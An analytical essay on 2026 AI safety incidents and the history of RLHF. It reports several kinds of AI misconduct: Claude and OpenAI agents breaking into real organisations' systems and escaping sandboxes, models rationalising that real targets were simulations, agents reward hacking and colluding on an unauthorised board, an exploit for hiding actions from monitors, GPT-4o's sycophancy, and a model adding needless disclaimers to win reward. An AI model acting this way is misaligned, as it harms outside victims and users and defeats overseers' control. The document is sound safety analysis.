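Most controlled experiments use models smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic's September 2026 investigation of four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems is a partial exception. All four happened during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

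The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly claimed that the internet it had reached was a simulation, despite good evidence that it was real. When the investigators replayed the episode with stronger evidence, the model was more willing to admit that it might do real harm but mostly continued anyway. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

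Anthropic calls this biased reasoning: the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. To test whether training could reduce it, the company continued Mythos 5's training in two ways from the same halfway point. One run produced the released model, and the other included more exercises in respecting appropriate limits. In one such exercise, a legitimate restriction makes the task impossible, and the model is rewarded only if it accepts failure.

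On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the halfway point. It fell to 4.1 in the released model and to 2.8 in the version with more of these exercises. The two versions shared the same pretraining and size, so this is good evidence that safety training can improve a very capable model's judgement about limits. However, the released version also had a penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the extra exercises may not explain the whole difference. A model did the scoring, and the scenarios were simulated.

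Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

The incident with Claude Opus 4.7 had a simpler remedy. That model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The investigators replayed the point where it found the company and varied what it could see:

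| Information added to the replay | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

After the notice on the system, nearly all of the remaining actions only read information. The original instructions had not specified which systems the exercise covered. A clear statement of authority changed this model's behavior when more evidence about what was real had not, and it did so without any change to the model's parameters. The same kind of statement might not have worked on Mythos 5.

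### More capable models without more restraint

Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the incidents. In one set of scenarios, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted area. In another, the model could not finish a coding task without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
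|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the older, less capable models in the first column, but Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic describes as the most capable of these models, attempted no escapes. Differences in training fit this pattern better than a steady effect of capability in either direction, although the table doesn't show which differences mattered.

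The models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had said that something about the situation was fake, which was true because the runs were simulations. This is almost the reverse of the problem in the Apollo study. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects someone to check, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Test scores can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

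### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was running with reduced safeguards and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

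Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct over six days on OpenAI's premises. There were about 1,200 agents, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They were supposed to work separately but shared information on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. The investigation was independent, but OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

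The agents could clearly do difficult work together, but they lacked a reason to stop. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents noted in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority, but carried on.

OpenAI traces part of this to training. During a run that contributed to the research model, attempts to get round the intended task and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes one agent that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This is reward hacking, and it resembles the second explanation for the blackmail that Kutasov and colleagues had set aside, that it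 was a side effect of training for other abilities.

Anthropic's experiments give this account some support. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack with easy technical steps, so that the result would depend on the models' willingness rather than their skill. None of eight released Claude models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged reward hacking attacked it in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%). The released Opus 4.8 was the same size and attacked in none of its runs, so the difference came from training.

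The software around a model also affects its conduct. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. The figure is the company's own and applies to a test created after the incident. If the figure is right, the same parameters can produce very different conduct, and a test with reduced safeguards shows more about what a model might do without them than about how it will behave for customers.

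Human oversight also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier signs that models were escaping their test environments. Better isolation or a quicker response could have prevented the damage even if the models had behaved no better.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for security-related requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

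A model needs both willingness and skill to complete such an attack. To use invented figures, if two models each attempted it in 40% of runs, and the weaker one succeeded in 15% of its attempts and the stronger one in 75%, they would complete the attack in 6% and 30% of runs, despite overstepping equally often. Astra may therefore be no more inclined to overstep than Sol, but it can do more damage when it does. The result is also compatible with OpenAI's claim that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, if that claim rests on more ordinary tasks.

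The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is a more direct warning because it reportedly was more persistent and had less regard for permission. OpenAI found a similar pattern in the Hugging Face incident, where persistence was useful until the tasks became impossible.

None of these cases isolates the effect of scale. Astra and Sol differ in training as well as capability, GPT-6.1 Astra has no published test figures, and the main model in the Hugging Face incident was about the same scale as Sol. To isolate it, researchers would have to give several sizes of one model the same training as agents, then count attempts to exceed their limits separately from successes. The 2026 evidence does rule out the hope that a sufficiently capable model will stay within its limits without being trained to.

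### Automating the search for better training

Finding the right training data has so far taken researchers a lot of time. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether AI agents could do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small open models. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

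The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%. One that closes the whole gap on the first and none on the second scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by closing the gap on only the easy benchmarks. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

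For all ten problems, the best method improved the agents' results on a further benchmark not used in their training, and the gain carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This evidence about scale is encouraging but covers a short range, since most of the original models had only 2 billion to 4 billion parameters.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems the humans worked on. The researchers who ran the comparison acknowledge that its design favours the agents. The humans had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

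A second experiment used a model closer to a commercial one. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5's best method used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, had closed 72%.

The agents worked on problems that people had already identified and built tests for, and many of their methods refined published ones, so it would be wrong to conclude that 2,000 examples can nearly replace a safety team. As in Canale's experiment with a hidden behaviour, correcting a fault is much easier once someone knows what it is. Anthropic's ordinary tests before release had given no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's.

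The automated researchers themselves needed supervision. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat.

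## Who developed feedback training, and whether it would have come anyway

Safety training clearly changed how particular models behaved, but other people might soon have developed the same techniques anyway. RLHF is the best case to study because its history is well documented and one of its main developers has publicly argued with a critic about what would have happened without it.

### Learning from people's choices

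In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the program was then trained to score highly with that network. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write down.

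The researchers came mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, and from the start they gave both safety and practical reasons for the work. A simple hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well without giving people what they want, and they connected this problem with concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also said that solving it would greatly expand what reinforcement learning could be used for.

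The basic idea was older. Knox and Stone trained agents from human feedback as early as 2009, and their TAMER system also learned a reward function. Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from people's preferences in 2012 and 2014, and Christiano and colleagues say their own algorithm follows the same basic approach. Their way of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had tested it with simulated answers. Even the formula that turns rewards into predicted choices comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

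P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / ( e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) )

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(R₁) gives σ(R₁ − R₂), the same expression that InstructGPT's reward model later used for written answers.

The 2017 work made the idea practical on a much larger scale. Akrour and colleagues had worked with at most four degrees of freedom and hand-defined features, while the robots in the 2017 work had dozens of degrees of freedom and the reward model was a neural network. Short clips also let Christiano and colleagues collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues in less than ten times the human time.

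Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He wanted to show that it was practical because his more ambitious proposals depended on such training. One was iterated amplification, in which people use AI assistants to judge work they could not judge alone. He first planned to simulate the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

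### Moving to language

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017 with Alec Radford's help, but the results were not good enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI that year and in 2018 started a larger team to work on language. He was interested in debate between AI systems and saw human feedback as the first step towards it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote story continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well because the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences, although labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers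 were using copying as a quick check of accuracy.

They described the work as important "both from a capability and safety perspective". For capability, they argued that training by imitation cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when generating its own text, and that automatic scores are poor substitutes for human judgement. For safety, they wanted to prepare for methods such as debate and amplification, which require people and models to communicate in language.

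Outside researchers had already developed some parts of the method. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues rewarded a model for following music theory and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues adopted that penalty. Kreutzer and colleagues used human ratings to train translation systems in 2018. In 2019, at about the same time as the OpenAI team, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward from 2,500 human ratings of news summaries and trained a model against it with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that someone else would have applied the idea to language, though not that they would have turned it into a general assistant as quickly.

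Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the next project as the work of OpenAI's Reflection team, led by Christiano. The team collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

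Stiennon and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with human feedback, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 61% of comparisons. The figure for a supervised model ten times larger was 43%. At 6.7 billion parameters, longer summaries explained about a third of the difference in preference between feedback and supervised training. The researchers said they were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. Much of what they added to the earlier work was practical, such as larger models and better ways to work with labellers.

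### From summaries to ChatGPT

By then the method seemed ready for use in products, according to Christiano. Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of putting it into products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike took over his team. Lowe and Leike then led the InstructGPT project.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to find out how alignment methods worked with real customers, because earlier research had mostly been theoretical or used small artificial tasks. They also wanted a method that reduced a model's capabilities only slightly, since developers might not adopt one that reduced them a lot. They argued that, for their customers' requests, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

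When this project collected its data, OpenAI's customers were already using earlier InstructGPT models, which the company had trained only on human-written demonstrations. So OpenAI had deployed an assistant trained by imitation, the alternative that later became central to the argument.

The development of ChatGPT had a different leader. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing a 2024 interview, says OpenAI co-founder John Schulman led its creation, and Kara Manke of UC Berkeley says he led the reinforcement learning team that developed it. Schulman had also worked on InstructGPT and led the development of PPO, the algorithm InstructGPT used, so ChatGPT was not a separate invention.

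Some of those involved doubted that a chatbot would succeed. According to techyes (2024), apparently a reposted news article, the team saw chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents. They considered a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but Schulman argued for keeping it general. Some people wanted to wait for GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by some estimates it had 100 million users two months later (MIT Technology Review, *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from*, 2023).

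### The argument between Christiano and Habryka

In early 2023 Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He said that someone would have developed it sooner or later, and that it was not yet very important to companies' revenue. He also said that imitation learning (supervised training on good answers) worked nearly as well, and that simpler fixes could deal with many obvious problems.

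Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to commercial use and was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to about \$10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

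Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. The public could talk to ChatGPT directly, and it was much easier to try than GPT-3, which had been a service for developers. The underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3, but most people did not notice until ChatGPT became popular. He expected that training on good dialogues without reinforcement learning would have had a very similar effect. He thought that even without ChatGPT, people would have discovered what language models could do, probably by the release of GPT-4.

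They eventually put numbers on the disagreement. All of the figures are personal guesses from a comment thread, and none comes from a study.

| Question | Christiano's guess | Habryka's guess |
|---|---|---|
| How much of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF? | A modest part | At least half |
| How much investment in AI did ChatGPT add? | \$10 billion is probably reasonable, if total investment is \$200–500 billion | About \$10 billion |
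| How far did ChatGPT bring powerful AI forward? | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka reached his investment figure by assuming that total AI investment in 2023 would be \$200–500 billion and could vary by about half. He also assumed that products such as ChatGPT accounted for about half of that variation, or \$50–125 billion. ChatGPT's \$10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI product of recent years.

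Christiano at first objected that if every important event got this much credit, the total would be far too large. He later pointed out that independent effects partly cancel out. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by \$10 billion, their combined effect is typically √100 × \$10 billion, or \$100 billion. So an estimate of \$10 billion for one event need not be absurd, but neither man had data to test it.

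Much of their remaining disagreement on timing was about what the money would buy. Habryka thought the investment that followed ChatGPT would go more directly into building very powerful systems than most AI spending, and so might be three to five times as effective at making them arrive sooner. He also worried about the number of companies joining the race.

Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is for the effect of releasing ChatGPT. He later guessed that everything he did on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. In the same note, he said he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimate its effect compared with the other training methods developers would have used.

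Part of the dispute arises because credit is hard to divide among factors that depend on one another. If ChatGPT needed both RLHF and an interface that anyone could use, Habryka could be right that RLHF was essential, and Christiano could be right that the interface was too.

### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The main question is how good ChatGPT would have been without reinforcement learning. Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model answers that people had rated highly. It trained text-davinci-003, which came out shortly before ChatGPT, by reinforcement learning, using PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons suggesting that text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement.

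This supports him, but less than it might seem. OpenAI said that models trained by the same method could have used different data, so the two models may have differed in other ways. Text-davinci-002 had also already learned from human ratings. The comparison is therefore some evidence about the value of reinforcement learning, but little evidence about what would have happened if nobody had collected people's judgements of models' answers.

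Earlier experiments found larger gains, such as InstructGPT's 73% win rate against its supervised version. The gap in the summarising study was also large, but the supervised model there had imitated summaries by ordinary Reddit users, some of them poor. Imitating carefully written examples would have narrowed the gap. On this evidence, I find "nearly as well" a little generous to imitation, though the gap between imitation and feedback training is much smaller than the gap between the original GPT-3 and a model trained to follow instructions.

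Average quality may also be the wrong thing to measure for a public product. The writer Gwern pointed out in the same discussion that ordinary tests show little about how a model behaves when hostile users try to make it misbehave. Suppose one model gives an embarrassing answer in 1 of 10,000 conversations and another in 1 of 100,000. Testing both on a few hundred prompts would probably show no difference. With 10 million conversations a day, the first model would produce 1,000 embarrassing answers and the second 100, and a company might withdraw the first but release the second.

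Habryka thought this was where RLHF mattered most, because earlier chatbots had gotten into trouble for saying offensive things. His argument is plausible, but he had no measurements of how often text-davinci-002 and 003 failed under attack. His claim that RLHF was almost the only change since GPT-3 is harder to defend. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model, and one user's test suggested that ChatGPT could take much more of a conversation into account.

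### What others were already building

Google's FLAN and the T0 project show that researchers with no special interest in safety were also teaching models to follow instructions. Sanh, Webson and colleagues developed T0 through BigScience, an open research collaboration, and described it in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). They wanted a model that could do unfamiliar tasks without being enormous and that was less sensitive to the wording of requests. They describe FLAN as concurrent work.

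To create the training data, 36 people from 24 institutions helped turn existing datasets into requests in ordinary English. For example, a question about whether one sentence follows from another could become "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with the two sentences filled in. They wrote several versions of each request, which taught the model not to depend on one wording.

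The main T0 model had 11 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets that T0 had not trained on. It outperformed its own starting model on all 11. FLAN's training had made an 8-billion-parameter model worse on unfamiliar tasks, so the size a model needs to benefit from instruction training evidently depends on how the training is done.

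Two groups reached this point in the same year, so models would very likely have learned to follow instructions without OpenAI's alignment researchers. These models would have been less useful at first, judging by InstructGPT's wins over the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3. They would also have needed separate training to refuse requests. Sanh and colleagues left potentially harmful content out of their collection of requests, so T0 had little chance to learn what to refuse.

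Habryka's best evidence that RLHF was not an obvious next step is how long other companies went without it. He said that no capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI had set up its own RLHF system by the time ChatGPT appeared. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time since GPT-3's release at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his point because companies had longer to develop RLHF.

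The delay does not show how much longer other developers would have waited. Before ChatGPT, there was little proof that a general chatbot could make money, and even its developers had doubts. Its success gave other developers a strong reason to use the same kind of training. Meta released its Llama 2 chat models, which used RLHF, in 2023. But Meta could learn from several years of published research, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly it would have developed the method without that research.

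The delay also weakens an argument that Habryka remembered Christiano making before ChatGPT, namely that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial use, more people working on capabilities would already be studying it. This argument assumes that companies recognise valuable opportunities quickly, but techyes's account suggests that they can miss one even when their own researchers are building it.

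The two also disagreed about who counts as an independent developer. Christiano thought Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good anyway, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka objected that Schulman was himself motivated partly by safety and might have avoided the work if someone had convinced him that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Unless Schulman would have worked on RLHF without a safety motive, his example isn't evidence that ordinary product development would have produced it.

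Later methods give mixed evidence on whether feedback training would have come anyway. Direct preference optimisation shows that the original recipe was not the only workable one, but it descends from RLHF, so it can't show what people would have invented without RLHF. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks of mathematics and code is a better example of another route, because developers had a clear reason to want it for making models more capable. But training models to solve problems this way would not by itself have taught them how to treat users.

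### The case of Bing's chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, known by its internal name Sydney, was sometimes aggressive towards users. Gwern inferred from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a natural test of the dispute, reasoning that if a company with access to OpenAI's technology had used the next-best method and produced an unusable product, RLHF had made a large commercial difference.

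The case would be strong evidence if Gwern's account of the training were known to be true, but it was a guess. Another participant agreed that Microsoft had probably trained the chatbot badly, but noted that it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA did not. Neither of those models had used RLHF, so poor supervised training could explain the problem. Habryka was sceptical and suggested a bet.

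Bing also searched the web, which ChatGPT did not do at the time, and some users put text online for Bing to find, hoping to influence its answers. Web search may therefore have contributed to Bing's problems, along with the different training. The comparison shows that access to a strong base model does not guarantee a well-behaved product, but it can't show how much of the difference in behavior came from RLHF.

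### Why an inevitable technique can still matter

One critic argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal. By the critic's reasoning, nobody who scaled up language models would have had any effect on AI progress either, because someone else would have done it later.

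The counterfactual contribution of developing a technique is often the effect of having it earlier. Suppose RLHF prevents 1,000 harmful answers a month, and another group would have produced an equally good version 18 months later. The original developers then prevented 18,000 harmful answers. Answers prevented after those 18 months count only if the original version was better or changed what the other group did. If the other group had been one month behind, the total would be 1,000.

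If RLHF would have been developed anyway, its developers deserve less blame for speeding up commercial AI, but also less credit for making models safer. Christiano therefore has to argue that RLHF brought safety research forward by more than it brought powerful AI forward. His reasons were that researchers could not study the problems that remain after RLHF until someone had built it, and that RLHF was only a small part of what was making AI more capable.

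He also thought holding RLHF back would gain less time than it appeared to. People would underestimate what existing models could do, then increase investment more abruptly once they found out. The resulting burst of progress would cancel part of the delay.

The net benefit of developing RLHF early depends on how much the work speeds up powerful AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that safety researchers develop RLHF a year early, so follow-up research can start 52 weeks sooner. If their work also brings powerful AI forward by one week, they gain 52 weeks at the beginning and lose one at the end. If it brings powerful AI forward by 16 weeks, they lose 16. In both cases, they gain more than they lose if every week is equally valuable.

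The weeks probably aren't equally valuable. Christiano himself expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. In the first case, the early work is worthwhile unless a late week is worth more than 52 early ones. In the second, the threshold is only 3.25. So someone can agree with Christiano that RLHF was inevitable and that having it earlier helped research, and still agree with Habryka that developing it early was a mistake.

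Christiano also conceded that most of the methods meant to build on RLHF did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, but he underestimated the scale needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could perhaps have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. If so, the early weeks were worth less than he had hoped, and a smaller acceleration would cancel their value.

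## How commercial development adds to control and takes from it

Companies have commercial reasons to make models controllable, besides preventing disasters. A customer who asks for two paragraphs and gets five has to shorten the text by hand, and will prefer a model that keeps to the requested length. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that techniques such as RLHF are often "pragmatically useful and economically valuable", and expresses the hope that this value will lead other developers to invest more in safety. It is hard to measure how much customers pay for control, because companies seldom sell two models that differ only in how well they follow instructions.

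Companies also have the most commercial reason to fix faults that their own users can see and dislike. Customers notice at once when a model ignores an instruction, but they may not notice flattery, or they may enjoy it. When an agent breaks into another organisation's systems, as several did in 2026, the victim may not be a customer.

Competition for staff can add to the pressure on companies to adopt responsible practices. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at the company. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which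 would give other companies a false idea of its importance.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour partly to the company's use of customer feedback.

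OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of those other changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

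A small change in weighting can reverse the model's behaviour. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 25% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.70 against 0.675. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 against 0.64. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

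The checks before release mostly looked good. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company's researchers had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but it had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured approval, which the new signal had trained the model to win.

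OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and by Sunday saw a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases, and that problems such as deception or unreliability can block a launch even when users like the model. It also learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

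Within a few days, public use exposed a fault that internal testing had missed, though the public bore the harm. The flattery was also unusually obvious, and a smaller increase might have kept raising approval scores without causing complaints. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with a model that gives them wrong advice.

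### Why a safety researcher might want a frontier model

Revenue also pays for models that few researchers could otherwise study. Anthropic says it exists largely because it believes safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of their time. *Core views* gives four reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only with large models. Researchers also need to know how safety methods change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of the danger.

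Some earlier results support this. RLHF seemed to harm Anthropic's small models but not its large ones, and Christiano found that debate and similar methods needed about 100 times the scale he had expected. Only Anthropic could easily have run the experiment in which it finished training Mythos 5 in two different ways.

A company that accepts the argument has to keep up with its competitors. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's plans, says the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. It lists a shortage of computing power, a failed pretraining run and a missed advance in methods as threats to that access. Anthropic acknowledges that its research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety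 research at first, and began releasing Claude once its lead over publicly available models had shrunk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had already answered part of this argument in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), where they say that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then use the results. Plenty of people work on capabilities, while many important safety problems get little attention. Hendrycks and Mazeika also doubt that a company with good motives could reliably keep a large lead over its rivals, and suggest that the resources needed to try might do more good in safety research.

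Their reply weakens the case for building frontier models more than the case for studying them. Outsiders can study such models without building one, if a company lets them. During a pilot review at OpenAI, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

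Developers now find faults in one generation of models, try obvious remedies and see how these work in the next. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* argues that this could fail once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because safeguards that hold for a slightly stronger model may not hold for an enormously stronger one. Today's experiments can't settle this, since most of them compare models much closer in capability than those the post discusses.

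### When a safety technique improves the product

Hendrycks and Mazeika are mainly concerned about what they call capabilities externalities, which are gains in general ability that come as a side effect of safety work. Suppose a researcher trying to improve on model A could build model B, which is safer and equally capable, or model C, which is as safe as B but more capable. B is clearly an improvement, but C is harder to judge because greater capability can prevent some failures and make others worse.

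Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that training a model on human preferences can make it more capable in general, because users prefer smarter models. They therefore want researchers to measure a technique's effect on both safety and capability, and to show that it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers would avoid raising capability at all. For instance, instead of learning which answers users like, a model could learn moral considerations and things that people value for their own sake, such as friendship.

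RLHF would have done quite well on part of this test, since it hardly changed GPT-4's exam scores. But exam scores don't measure a technique's effect on the market. Habryka's complaint about RLHF and ChatGPT was that if a technique makes a model much easier to use, more people buy the model, and the company and its rivals may invest more in the next one. A technique can therefore add almost nothing to a model's own capabilities but do a lot to advance capabilities through investment, which is much harder to measure.

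Better safeguards can also lead companies to release models sooner. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has put off the general release of some frontier models until it gets better at detecting and preventing misuse. Better safeguards would let it sell those models sooner, but would also make them safer to release. Whether the net effect is good depends on how well the safeguards work and what Anthropic would have done without them. Hendrycks and Mazeika note a related worry that safety work could create a false sense of security and bring releases forward.

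Anthropic responds that RLHF was a foundation for later safety work, including its own research on debate and automated testing. It also expects such techniques to make AI systems more useful as assistants in alignment research. These benefits are real, but that doesn't mean they outweigh the downsides of faster progress.

Mowshowitz makes a more recent version of the objection. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can succeed and others copy its practices. Mowshowitz replies that by racing to build the most capable AI, Anthropic also encourages others to race, and that a company in second place could still set a good example. He also thinks Anthropic's current standard is far too low to justify the racing. This dispute is hard to settle, as the one over RLHF was, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without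 Anthropic.

### Training tasks that reward cheating

Commercial development can also make a particular model harder to control through the tasks used to train it. To make agents better at coding and other work, developers build many reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks scored automatically. If the scoring is flawed, training can teach reward hacking, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

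Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 staff noticed two problems with Mythos Preview, which was then in training. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

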